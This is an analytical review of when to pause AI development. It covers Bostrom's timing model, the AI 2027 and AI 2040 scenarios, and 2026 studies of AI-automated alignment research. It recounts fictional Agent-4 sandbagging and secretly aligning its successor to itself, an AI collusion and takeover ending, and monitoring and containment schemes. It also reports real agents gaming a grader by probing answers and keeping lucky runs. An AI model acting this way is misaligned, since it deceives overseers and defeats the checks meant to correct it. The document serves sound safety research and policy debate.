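During the pause, the company stops increasing its models' general capabilities. It tries to make them trustworthy and better at safety research, and may train narrow skills they lack. It also uses AI labour to gain more time, for example by designing ways to verify a treaty or producing evidence of danger that might persuade governments.

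As in Finnveden's estimate, the main reason to wait is that each month of the lead will then produce more research. Suppose a company can stop for six months. If it stops when AI makes safety research three times as fast, it gets 18 months of work at the old pace. If it waits until the speedup is 20 times, it gets ten years of work. These multipliers are invented. The distillation points out an unstated assumption that reaching that level of AI capability is fairly safe compared with going past it.

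The draft gives several reasons to stop sooner. The company may be unable to control models that capable, or its lead may be large enough that it doesn't need to hurry. And if China's progress comes mostly from stolen American models, an early slowdown puts the United States at very little disadvantage, because China slows down too.

Going further before handing over could make sense if more capable models would speed up the safety work. The draft expresses doubt that they would, predicting that human checking will limit the pace, as it did in Leike's plan.

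They are not confident in Plan C. They write that a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome", because such a short lead doesn't provide enough safety. They also expect real companies to do worse, by building past the point where they should stop and letting control pass to AI systems without deciding to hand it over. One alternative they discuss is for the company to stop, let rivals overtake it, and offer them its safety research. They think chief executives would be very unlikely to agree to this, but that it might look like the obviously right choice in hindsight. Clymer had proposed something similar as a last resort.

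### Bostrom's surgery

Plan C takes the length of the lead as given and addresses when to use it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mostly ignores rivals and asks how long people would want to wait if they could choose. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Superintelligence might be fatal, but about 170,000 people die every day without it.

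In his simplest version, people launch superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

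People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's timing model has four inputs:

- m₀ is the present death rate, 1/40 or 2.5% a year.
- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07% a year.
- p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- r is the speed at which safety work lowers that chance. If the work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

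If people launch after t years, the average person can expect to live this many more years:

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the time they can expect afterwards, allowing for the chance that they die while waiting and the chance that the launch kills them. The delay that makes the total as large as possible is

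t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the amount in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. Some of the results are:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
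| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, apparently by mistake, since his formula gives 31.4.

In the model behind these figures, about 2.5% of the people now alive die during each year of waiting, so waiting is worthwhile only while another year of safety work lowers the risk by roughly that many percentage points. The exact threshold is a little lower, because people who would have died in a failed launch lose nothing by waiting. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, a risk of 50% falls by five points in the first year, which justifies waiting. Once the risk is down to about 19%, another year removes less than two points, and launching becomes the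 better choice.

Safety work therefore favours an early launch if it is very fast, because it is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays come when the work moves at an intermediate speed and the initial risk is high.

Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences, which matter most when safety work is slow. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of it a year, then in the basic model, people should launch immediately. If they value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, they should wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, they should once more launch immediately. If extra years matter less to people who already expect many, they should wait 4.4 years. When safety work halves the risk each year, the same changes only move the best delay between 3.2 and 3.9 years.

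### Why hurry first and pause later?

So far the model assumes that safety work goes at a constant speed. Bostrom thinks it will speed up sharply once developers have an AGI they could deploy, because researchers can then study the real system and perhaps use it to do safety research. He calls this a "safety windfall". The speedup doesn't last, because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

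In one of his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives. The rate then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that. An initial risk of 50% falls to about 35% in under four months and to about 26% a year later. Another year would remove little more than one percentage point, so the best pause in the model is 1.3 years, which leaves about a one-in-four chance that launching kills everyone. With an initial risk of 5%, the best pause is 3.6 months, and with 80% it is 6.3 years.

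Bostrom also considers a case in which people can choose how quickly to reach AGI. Suppose it would normally take 20 years, and safety work removes 5% of an initial 50% risk each year until then. The best choice in his model would be to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and launch it 1.3 years later. Taking the full 20 years and then pausing for the best length of time would reduce the risk to about 10%, but about 40% of the people alive at the start would have died by then.

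Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also thinks pauses are easier to control than the arrival of AGI, which depends on technical difficulty and intense competition.

In another version of the model, the length of the pause depends on test results. Nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but developers test it whenever safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. They launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster safety work in the later years, testing shortens the wait by about two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge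 are willing to act on the results.

### One year early or one year late

An example with invented numbers shows what the case for a late pause depends on. Suppose that without a delay, developers would launch a system with a 40% chance of killing everyone, but they can pause for a year first, either before the system exists or after. The year of safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk if the pause is early and 40% if it is late. Of every 1,000 people alive on the original launch date, 25 die during the extra year.

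| Choice | Risk at launch | Expected survivors out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 40% | 600 |
| One year early | 38% | 605 |
| One year late | 24% | 741 |
| One year late, but safety work removes only 3% of the risk | 38.8% | 597 |

The year of delay results in 25 deaths whenever it happens, so whether an early or late delay is better depends on how much safety work gets done in that year. Less might get done in a late year if researchers had already learned most of what they needed from weaker models, or if the company spent that year preparing products. The early year would then be better.

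The late year could also be dangerous itself. Bostrom's basic model puts all the risk from AI at the moment of launch, though he acknowledges that there may be no single moment. A company that uses a very capable system for research throughout its pause could lose control of it before releasing anything. In this example, the early year would be better if the chance of such a disaster during the late year exceeded about 18%. Carlsmith's warning about pausing only after the sweet spot has passed is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

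A third assumption is that the late pause will happen. With these numbers, even a one-in-ten chance of a late one-year pause would save 14 lives on average, compared with about five for a guaranteed early one. But if the late pause removed only 10% of the risk, a one-in-ten chance of it would save about two.

### Whose lives count?

Bostrom's model uses a person-affecting view, meaning it counts the interests of people who already exist and gives no weight to future people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. This drew the strongest criticism in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit objected that the view doesn't even capture what existing people want, since many care about their children's lives and don't want the world to end. Another commenter argued that the choice of moral view settles the answer in advance, because gambling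 on AI will look attractive if only people now alive count and only AI can save them from death.

Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but thought it could be part of a more plausible one. He pointed out that his earlier work had mostly taken the opposite perspective, which gives great weight to future generations. In a 2003 paper, he had shown that even very long delays could be worthwhile from that perspective if they made extinction less likely.

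Suppose we care only about humanity's survival, and the risk of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1% a year, another invented figure. We would then weigh waiting against that 0.1% instead of the 2.5% annual death rate. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, it is best to wait about 38 years, until the risk is below 1%, compared with 9.4 years in Bostrom's basic model. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly concludes, without relying on one set of numbers, that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else that threatens humanity.

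The moral view has much less effect on whether a given year of delay should come early or late. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would also want that year to come when safety work is most productive, but they would want more years of delay and have less reason to rush towards AGI.

Other commenters thought Bostrom had left out important possibilities. AI could make people's lives worse than death, for example if a small group used it to dominate everyone else forever, and medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does consider the medical case. If death rates fell to 1/1,400 a year when AGI arrived, the best pause in the 50% scenario would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years for people who care more about the distant future. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. In the discussion, he added that AI short of superintelligence might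 speed up this medical research, which he considered another reason to pause as late as possible.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

Nobody has measured how quickly safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe. Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst of progress once AGI exists, but his rate of 70% a year is an assumption, and much of the case for a short, late pause follows from it. He begins the forum version of the paper by advising readers not to fixate on the numbers. One commenter complained of not knowing what to conclude from recommended delays that ranged from nothing to almost 1,000 years. Earlier work had the same difficulty. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) called any estimate of how much AI risk to accept "necessarily very speculative", but was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

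Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where the public would see less of it. If computers improved enough during a long pause, people might eventually be able to run dangerous models on consumer machines.

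Like Barnett, he worries that a government moratorium or an international ban could become permanent, which is partly why he finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries might agree to temporarily suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

A pause just before deployment may also be the hardest kind to carry out, given the commercial pressure that Leike had worried about. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises Bostrom as saying that a slowdown at the very end might make sense but is risky. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. In his 50% scenario, the best pause is 1.3 years, much longer than any such lead. But if he is right about the early burst of safety progress,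 the first four months would provide nearly two-thirds of the full pause's reduction in risk.

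## 2025 and 2026: slowdowns in the AI 2027 and AI 2040 scenarios

Bostrom's model can yield a recommended pause of 1.3 years, but it leaves out who would order the pause, what evidence they would have, and what their rivals would do during it. A scenario, which is a step-by-step story about the future that people can use to test a plan, has to fill in those details. Writing one can reveal that a plan depends on luck or an unlikely decision, but it can't show that the plan would work, because the writers choose how every experiment and vote turns out.

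The AI Futures Project has published two scenarios that include a slowdown. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) forecasts a race to superintelligence and has two endings, one with a slowdown and one without. *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) recommends a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, used to work at OpenAI. His team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. The team set the story in 2027 because its members thought AGI was more likely to arrive that year than in any other, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

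### How OpenBrain comes to a decision

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In January 2027, its model Agent-2 triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. By June, hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3 have raised that pace to ten times what it would be without AI. Agent-4 follows in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed. They make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, limited only by the computing power available for experiments.

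OpenBrain doesn't slow down when it reaches any of these levels. It considers doing so only when its researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them:

- When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been using some of its ability to do this work badly.
- Probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover, even when its task has nothing to do with them.
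- Researchers train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and find that their methods could not reliably detect or remove scheming.

This evidence is not conclusive, and the probes are known for false alarms. Sceptics inside the company argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 couldn't do much harm in a secure data centre with Agent-3 monitoring it. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system. But DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders hesitate.

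In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, government officials join the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee, which has to decide what to do about Agent-4. The chief executive suggests a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring while development continues at almost full speed.

### Six votes to four

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The next six months go like this:

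1. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share. They now have to write to one another in English, and weaker models read their messages and look for lies.
2. Several dozen outside alignment researchers join, which gives OpenBrain five times as much expertise. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, saved at different dates, about its earlier research. The copies can't agree on a story and contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to understand what happens inside models, and has hidden this so that it can align its successor to itself.
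3. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and returns to Agent-3 and other older models.
4. It trains Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but people can read its plans. It speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.
5. Researchers try many training methods on Safer-1 and read the models' reasoning to see what goals each method has produced. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned, readable and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.
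6. Safer-2 helps people check Safer-3, whose reasoning humans can no longer follow. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, which arrives in April 2028.

The last two steps are a version of Christiano's chain of handovers, starting from a model that people don't trust but can read. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that research has become too fast for humans to do alone, so OpenBrain uses Agent-4, which it strongly suspects of sabotage, to help train its replacement, Safer-1.

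By December OpenBrain has lost its lead. The President restores it by using the Defense Production Act, which gives him emergency powers over industry, to shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China has to take against them, also slow China's progress by 40%.

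Even so, DeepCent is close behind in April. Some people beg for more time before OpenBrain goes further with Safer-4, because AI systems wrote most of the evidence that it is safe. OpenBrain goes ahead anyway, and Safer-4 turns out to be aligned. It later makes a deal with DeepCent's misaligned superintelligence, and there is no war.

In the other ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. All this effort therefore delays it by four months.

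### The same vote, the other way

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 then does the alignment research its developers had hoped for, but for its own benefit, and designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. A reader of Mowshowitz's introduction to Plan A pointed out that this takes only about two months, which is roughly ten years of thinking at Agent-4's speed.

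In November, China offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President that they see no reason to stop when they are winning, and he agrees. Agent-5 gradually becomes a trusted adviser to most of the government. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves only themselves, and in mid-2030 the AI they designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

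Both endings assume that AI can do excellent alignment research. They differ in whether people find out in time whose interests that research serves. The scenario is therefore useful for thinking about sabotage, which Carlsmith considers one of the main ways automated alignment research could fail, but less useful for judging how hard alignment is.

The scenario also gives a reason to stop sooner than either ending does. *AI 2027* includes a guess at how well aligned each model is: Agent-2 is mostly aligned, Agent-3 is misaligned but not plotting against anyone, and Agent-4 is the first to work against the company deliberately. If OpenBrain had stopped at Agent-3 in the summer of 2027, it would have had AI that sped up research tenfold and wasn't trying to sabotage it. Agent-3 would still have been hard to use, because it is honest only about things its training could check and otherwise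 tells people what they want to hear, but that is a much smaller problem than Agent-4 secretly designing its own successor.

### Does the safety work succeed only because the story says so?

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they then wrote the slowdown ending from the same starting point, which took several attempts. They think slowing down was the better choice, but they do not endorse many of the other decisions in that ending. They say it makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and describe it as muddling through with luck, hard work and virtuous people winning power struggles.

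The most optimistic assumption in AI 2027 is that researchers can get from Safer-1 to Safer-2 in a month or two. AI 2027 describes how they search for a better training method, but this doesn't show that a real search would find one. Choosing methods by reading the resulting models' thoughts is also risky. If researchers try hundreds of methods and keep the one whose model has the most reassuring thoughts, they may have found a model that is good at writing reassuring thoughts. Leike worried about something similar when models are trained to pass safety tests. OpenBrain avoids directly training the reasoning to look good, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

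The main reply is that the ending was a best guess at how people might succeed from a bad starting point, and was never meant as evidence that alignment would go well. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited anyone more optimistic to write a better one. They thought Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be aiming for something like their ending, but after talking to people at the leading companies, they concluded that most didn't expect to have to slow down at all.

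The slowdown also depends heavily on the government. Several companies seemed close to the lead in early 2026, so the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gave OpenBrain two strong American rivals only a month behind. OpenBrain takes about three months to replace Agent-4 with an equally capable aligned model, so it would fall well behind these rivals unless the government stopped them too.

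In AI 2027 the government does stop them, but this creates another problem, because a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials ends up controlling a superintelligence. Some people in the project have fantasised about taking over the world. The scenario leaves open whether the committee gives up its power.

### Plan A

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had all worked on AI 2027, wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* with Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead, according to its thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project describes the scenario as what its writers think should happen and as "plausible enough to aim for". Without the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

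In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, explains that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country behaves realistically and cheats when it has a reason to.

In the late 2020s, a series of alarming developments convinces the US government that it can't control AI while it is racing China. The President proposes joint regulation, and China agrees. China has similar fears, and it is also losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Neither side trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both are trying to cheat:

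1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is fairly easy because few companies design such chips and few factories can make them.
2. They track down existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which inspectors from the other side can visit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

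Kokotajlo describes two further conditions in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies have to publish what they do in the data centres where they train frontier models, including their training methods and alignment techniques. Progress also has to be reversible. For example, the United States might put new data centres in Mongolia, and China might put its own in Canada, so that if the deal broke down, each country could destroy the other's data centres without starting a world war.

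### Where the ceiling stops

Under the agreement, AI development speeds up again before it stops. In the early 2030s, existing companies train stronger models, up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise together and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising, with AI at about the level of the best human geniuses. This is Plan A's late slowdown, since its purpose is to keep AI at a level where it can do expert research but people can still contain it. Alexander says the pause should last about ten years, though the scenario's dates allow only about five.

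These AI systems may not be aligned, so the plan relies mainly on preventing them from doing harm. They run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. Skilled people, and AIs posing as misaligned ones, keep testing the security. Since nobody is racing any more, companies have no reason to adopt methods that make a model's reasoning unreadable.

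The first research task is to make these systems trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. Billions of them can then do tens of billions of researcher-years of work on the rest of the problem. Plan A would thus provide more than a thousand times the work of Finnveden's 1.5 million AI researchers, who would complete about 11 million researcher-years during a six-month lead. Ideally, the researchers would replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI whose safety they could prove. Meanwhile, people and AIs would debate what values the later systems should have.

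Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, to prevent coups and wars. Human governments still make ordinary policy. Moving on to superintelligence requires still stronger evidence. The scenario has this step happen soon after the handover, but Alexander says that is only for the sake of the story, and that he would let the AIs take until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure.

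### From four months to ten years

| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain, followed by a leak | Governments' alarm about an approaching intelligence explosion |
| Who slows down | One company | The United States and China, joined by other countries |
| Level of AI during the alignment work | Starts below Agent-4 and soon passes it | Stays at about the level of top human geniuses |
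| Delay to superintelligence | Four months | Ten years |
| Protection from rivals | Taking over American rivals' computing power, and cyberattacks on China | Inspections and joint control of chips |

The delays differ so much partly because AI 2027 was a forecast. With a two-month lead and no agreement, OpenBrain could not wait much longer than it did. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen calls the current path a "really scary status quo" and wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. The extra time would also help governments deal with job losses and prevent a few companies or countries from gaining too much power. Plan A lets several companies in several countries reach similar levels, so no single committee would control the only superintelligence.

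The most important of Alexander's four reasons against a 50-year slowdown is that treaties break down. The agreements that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms will also improve until people can train dangerous AI on equipment that is easy to hide. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, continue in the meantime.

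The fourth reason is the 1.5% of chips that inspectors don't find. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. If China hides 1.5% of its chips, it has about 66 chips in inspected data centres for each hidden one. If the inspected chips double every year and the number of hidden ones stays the same, that ratio rises to about 2,100 after five years. The growing ratio is an argument for building data centres during the slowdown instead of freezing everything.

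### Who decides, and what if the deal collapses?

Building more data centres under the agreement makes its collapse more dangerous. If it failed in the mid-2030s, both countries would have AI at the level of top human experts and far more chips than when they signed, so a new race could be over very quickly. Plan A proposes destroying the new data centres in that case, but this would have to work during a crisis, when the two countries had just stopped cooperating. Both countries would also still know everything their researchers had published.

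Inspections can show what a data centre is doing, but people still have to judge whether it is too dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it covers in detail how to make computing power visible and how each side could destroy the other's, but contains no real procedure for making decisions. *Total research transparency would be nice* is more favourable and regards openness as the way those decisions get made, since everyone can see the research and argue about what to forbid. That would give regulators much better information, but it wouldn't determine who gives way if American scientists thought it was safe to raise the ceiling and Chinese scientists didn't.

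Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the harder problem is relative power. Plan A appeals to China because it gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. Those are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, while a deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Alexander's argument that China would welcome a tie is reasonable, but it explains only why China would agree. America's agreement depends on the story's assumption that America chooses wisely.

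A reader of the announcement doubted that American politicians would ever see AI and China as a single problem, and also thought that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would probably take over the AI companies. AI 2027 had included something close to such a takeover.

### People who want to stop sooner

Other critics think Plan A lets AI development continue for too long. In the forum discussion of the plan, one commenter put the chance of extinction or a loss of real human control at 98% if the big companies kept advancing roughly as they had so far. The commenter feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superintelligence possible on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless. The commenter therefore wanted restrictions on sharing AI research, almost the opposite of Plan A's openness.

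The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew such an algorithm. Each could run it in secret, which might end the agreement. The commenter conceded that this would still be very bad news, but hoped to delay the algorithm's discovery.

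The Plan A scenario also includes the option of a full stop, called "Plan S", which "might even be better than Plan A", according to one reply in the discussion. A contributor from Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario, preferred either Plan S or a version of Plan A that relies on restricting the supply of computing power, and thought such restrictions alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

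It is less clear what people would do with a longer stop. One commenter proposed using it to make humans more intelligent, as Yudkowsky and Soares would. The reply was that raising intelligence across the whole population would take more than 30 years, and that smarter people might simply build superintelligence faster. The commenter thought most smarter people would try to prevent that. The two sides also seem to disagree about how hard alignment is. Plan A's hold is long enough if billions of AI geniuses can solve alignment in five or ten years, but if nobody alive is close to understanding the problem, the hold may produce a huge amount of research that people can't judge.

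In Plan A, the United States negotiates with China before slowing down, which preserves its lead. Lifland, who worked on both scenarios, has since argued in his response to Anthropic for pausing before negotiating, although this would use up some of that lead.

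## 2026: how far AI systems can do alignment research

In 2026, AI agents beat human researchers at several alignment problems, each with a numerical score that the agents could try to raise. There is much less evidence about how well they do alignment work that depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a score measures the right thing. Whether AI is capable enough to trigger a late slowdown therefore depends on which parts of alignment research it must be able to do.

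### Nine agents and a problem from 2023

Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, helped run one of these tests. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong generalization, which Leike's OpenAI team had studied in 2023. The aim is to train a strong model well using only a weaker model's flawed answers.

The strong model had about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the weak one had half a billion. Both are tiny by 2026 standards, so each training run took less than two hours. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the kind of task that had given the worst results in the 2023 experiments.

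The experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own isolated computing environment. They gave each copy a different and fairly vague direction to explore.
2. The agents came up with methods, ran experiments and analysed the results by themselves. They posted their findings to a shared forum and could copy one another's code.
3. To test a method, an agent sent the strong model's predictions to a separate server. The server held the correct answers and sent back only the share of the performance gap recovered.
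4. The agents could do this as many times as they liked.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Two of the researchers | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Seven days | Five days, or 800 hours of agent work in total |
| What they did | Tuned four existing methods | Invented and tested methods of their own |
| Gap recovered | 23% | 97% |

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 90% if trained on correct answers. The people's best method would bring the strong model to about 67%, and the agents' best method to about 89%.

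The comparison favored the agents. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning old methods, while the agents could look for new ones. But the agents' work cost about $18,000, including computing power, or $22 an hour. At that price, $1 million buys about 45,000 hours of work, which would take one person more than 20 years full-time.

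Many of the agents' ideas were simple. One method measures how well the weak model's answer to each question fits the way the strong model internally groups similar questions, then trains the strong model only on the half with the best fit. This method recovered 75% of the gap.

The agents did better with some human direction, but not too much. Without assigned starting points, they soon converged on a few popular approaches. They also did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, because they rushed into full experiments when a quick, small test would have shown that an idea was wrong.

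### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues had tried to make cheating difficult, but they predicted none of the four tricks they describe:

- On maths questions, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On coding questions, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right.
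- They trained the same method many times with different random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer to that question.
- On coding questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither the weak model nor the strong one.

Some of these tricks, such as running code to check it, would be good practice elsewhere. But they defeated the purpose of this experiment, which stands in for a future in which people have no correct answers to look up. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

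The 97% figure comes from the chat task, which Wen and colleagues chose because it was the hardest to game. But the agents could try the test as often as they liked, so they were partly practicing on it. Testing the agents' methods on something new would be a fairer check.

### Did the methods carry over?

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods from the chat task to maths and coding, allowing changes only to their settings. The agents' best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

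They then used Anthropic's normal training systems to train Claude Sonnet 4 with a method that had earlier recovered 78% of the gap. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's own judgements well enough, having tried only one simple way to do so. That may be right, but a late slowdown needs methods that work on the strongest models, and this was the study's only test at that scale.

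A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had more success with larger models. It used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried to reduce one of ten known faults in a model and had to do so without making the model less capable. The faults included deceiving users, flattering them, and obeying prompts designed to get around safety training.

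The agents' methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. According to Anthropic, the best method also stayed effective in an audit that used longer conversations and, in a separate test, on a model 4.5 times as large. Guidance from experienced researchers did not improve the agents' results.

In an early test, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The resulting model's alignment scores were close to those of the released version. Published training recipes for open models use about 100 to 1,000 times as many examples.

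This is stronger evidence than the first study provided that AI can do alignment work that is useful in practice. But the agents trained against the same ten faults that the researchers measured, and the researchers warn that the result does not directly apply to alignment overall. A model can improve on all ten and still have another fault that nobody has thought to test for. In Karnofsky's story about stumbling into catastrophe, known incidents similarly become fewer while the danger grows.

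### Three companies, three measures

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Most of that research is not about alignment, but the figures are relevant to triggers such as Clymer's, which depend on how much AI speeds up AI research.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The figure can also jump when the work has changed only gradually. If Claude's part in many projects grew from slightly less than half to slightly more, the share it led could rise from almost nothing to a large percentage in a few months.

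OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the company has built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI also reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours in a day reaches 3.1 even if the agents find nothing useful, so the figure doesn't show that AI does three-quarters of OpenAI's research. The company says its overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will hold up the rest.

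In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". The company's internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

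The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, but AI could be contributing a great deal while progress stays on trend if progress would otherwise have slowed. The lab may also have changed its assessment, since the interview came out more than a month later.

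| Source | Finding | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Claude led 26% of AI research and development | Who led the work, as rated by Anthropic's models | How much faster the work went |
| OpenAI, August | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | How long agents ran | How much of the work was useful |
| Google DeepMind, October | No significant speed-up | How fast its models improved | How much of the research AI did |

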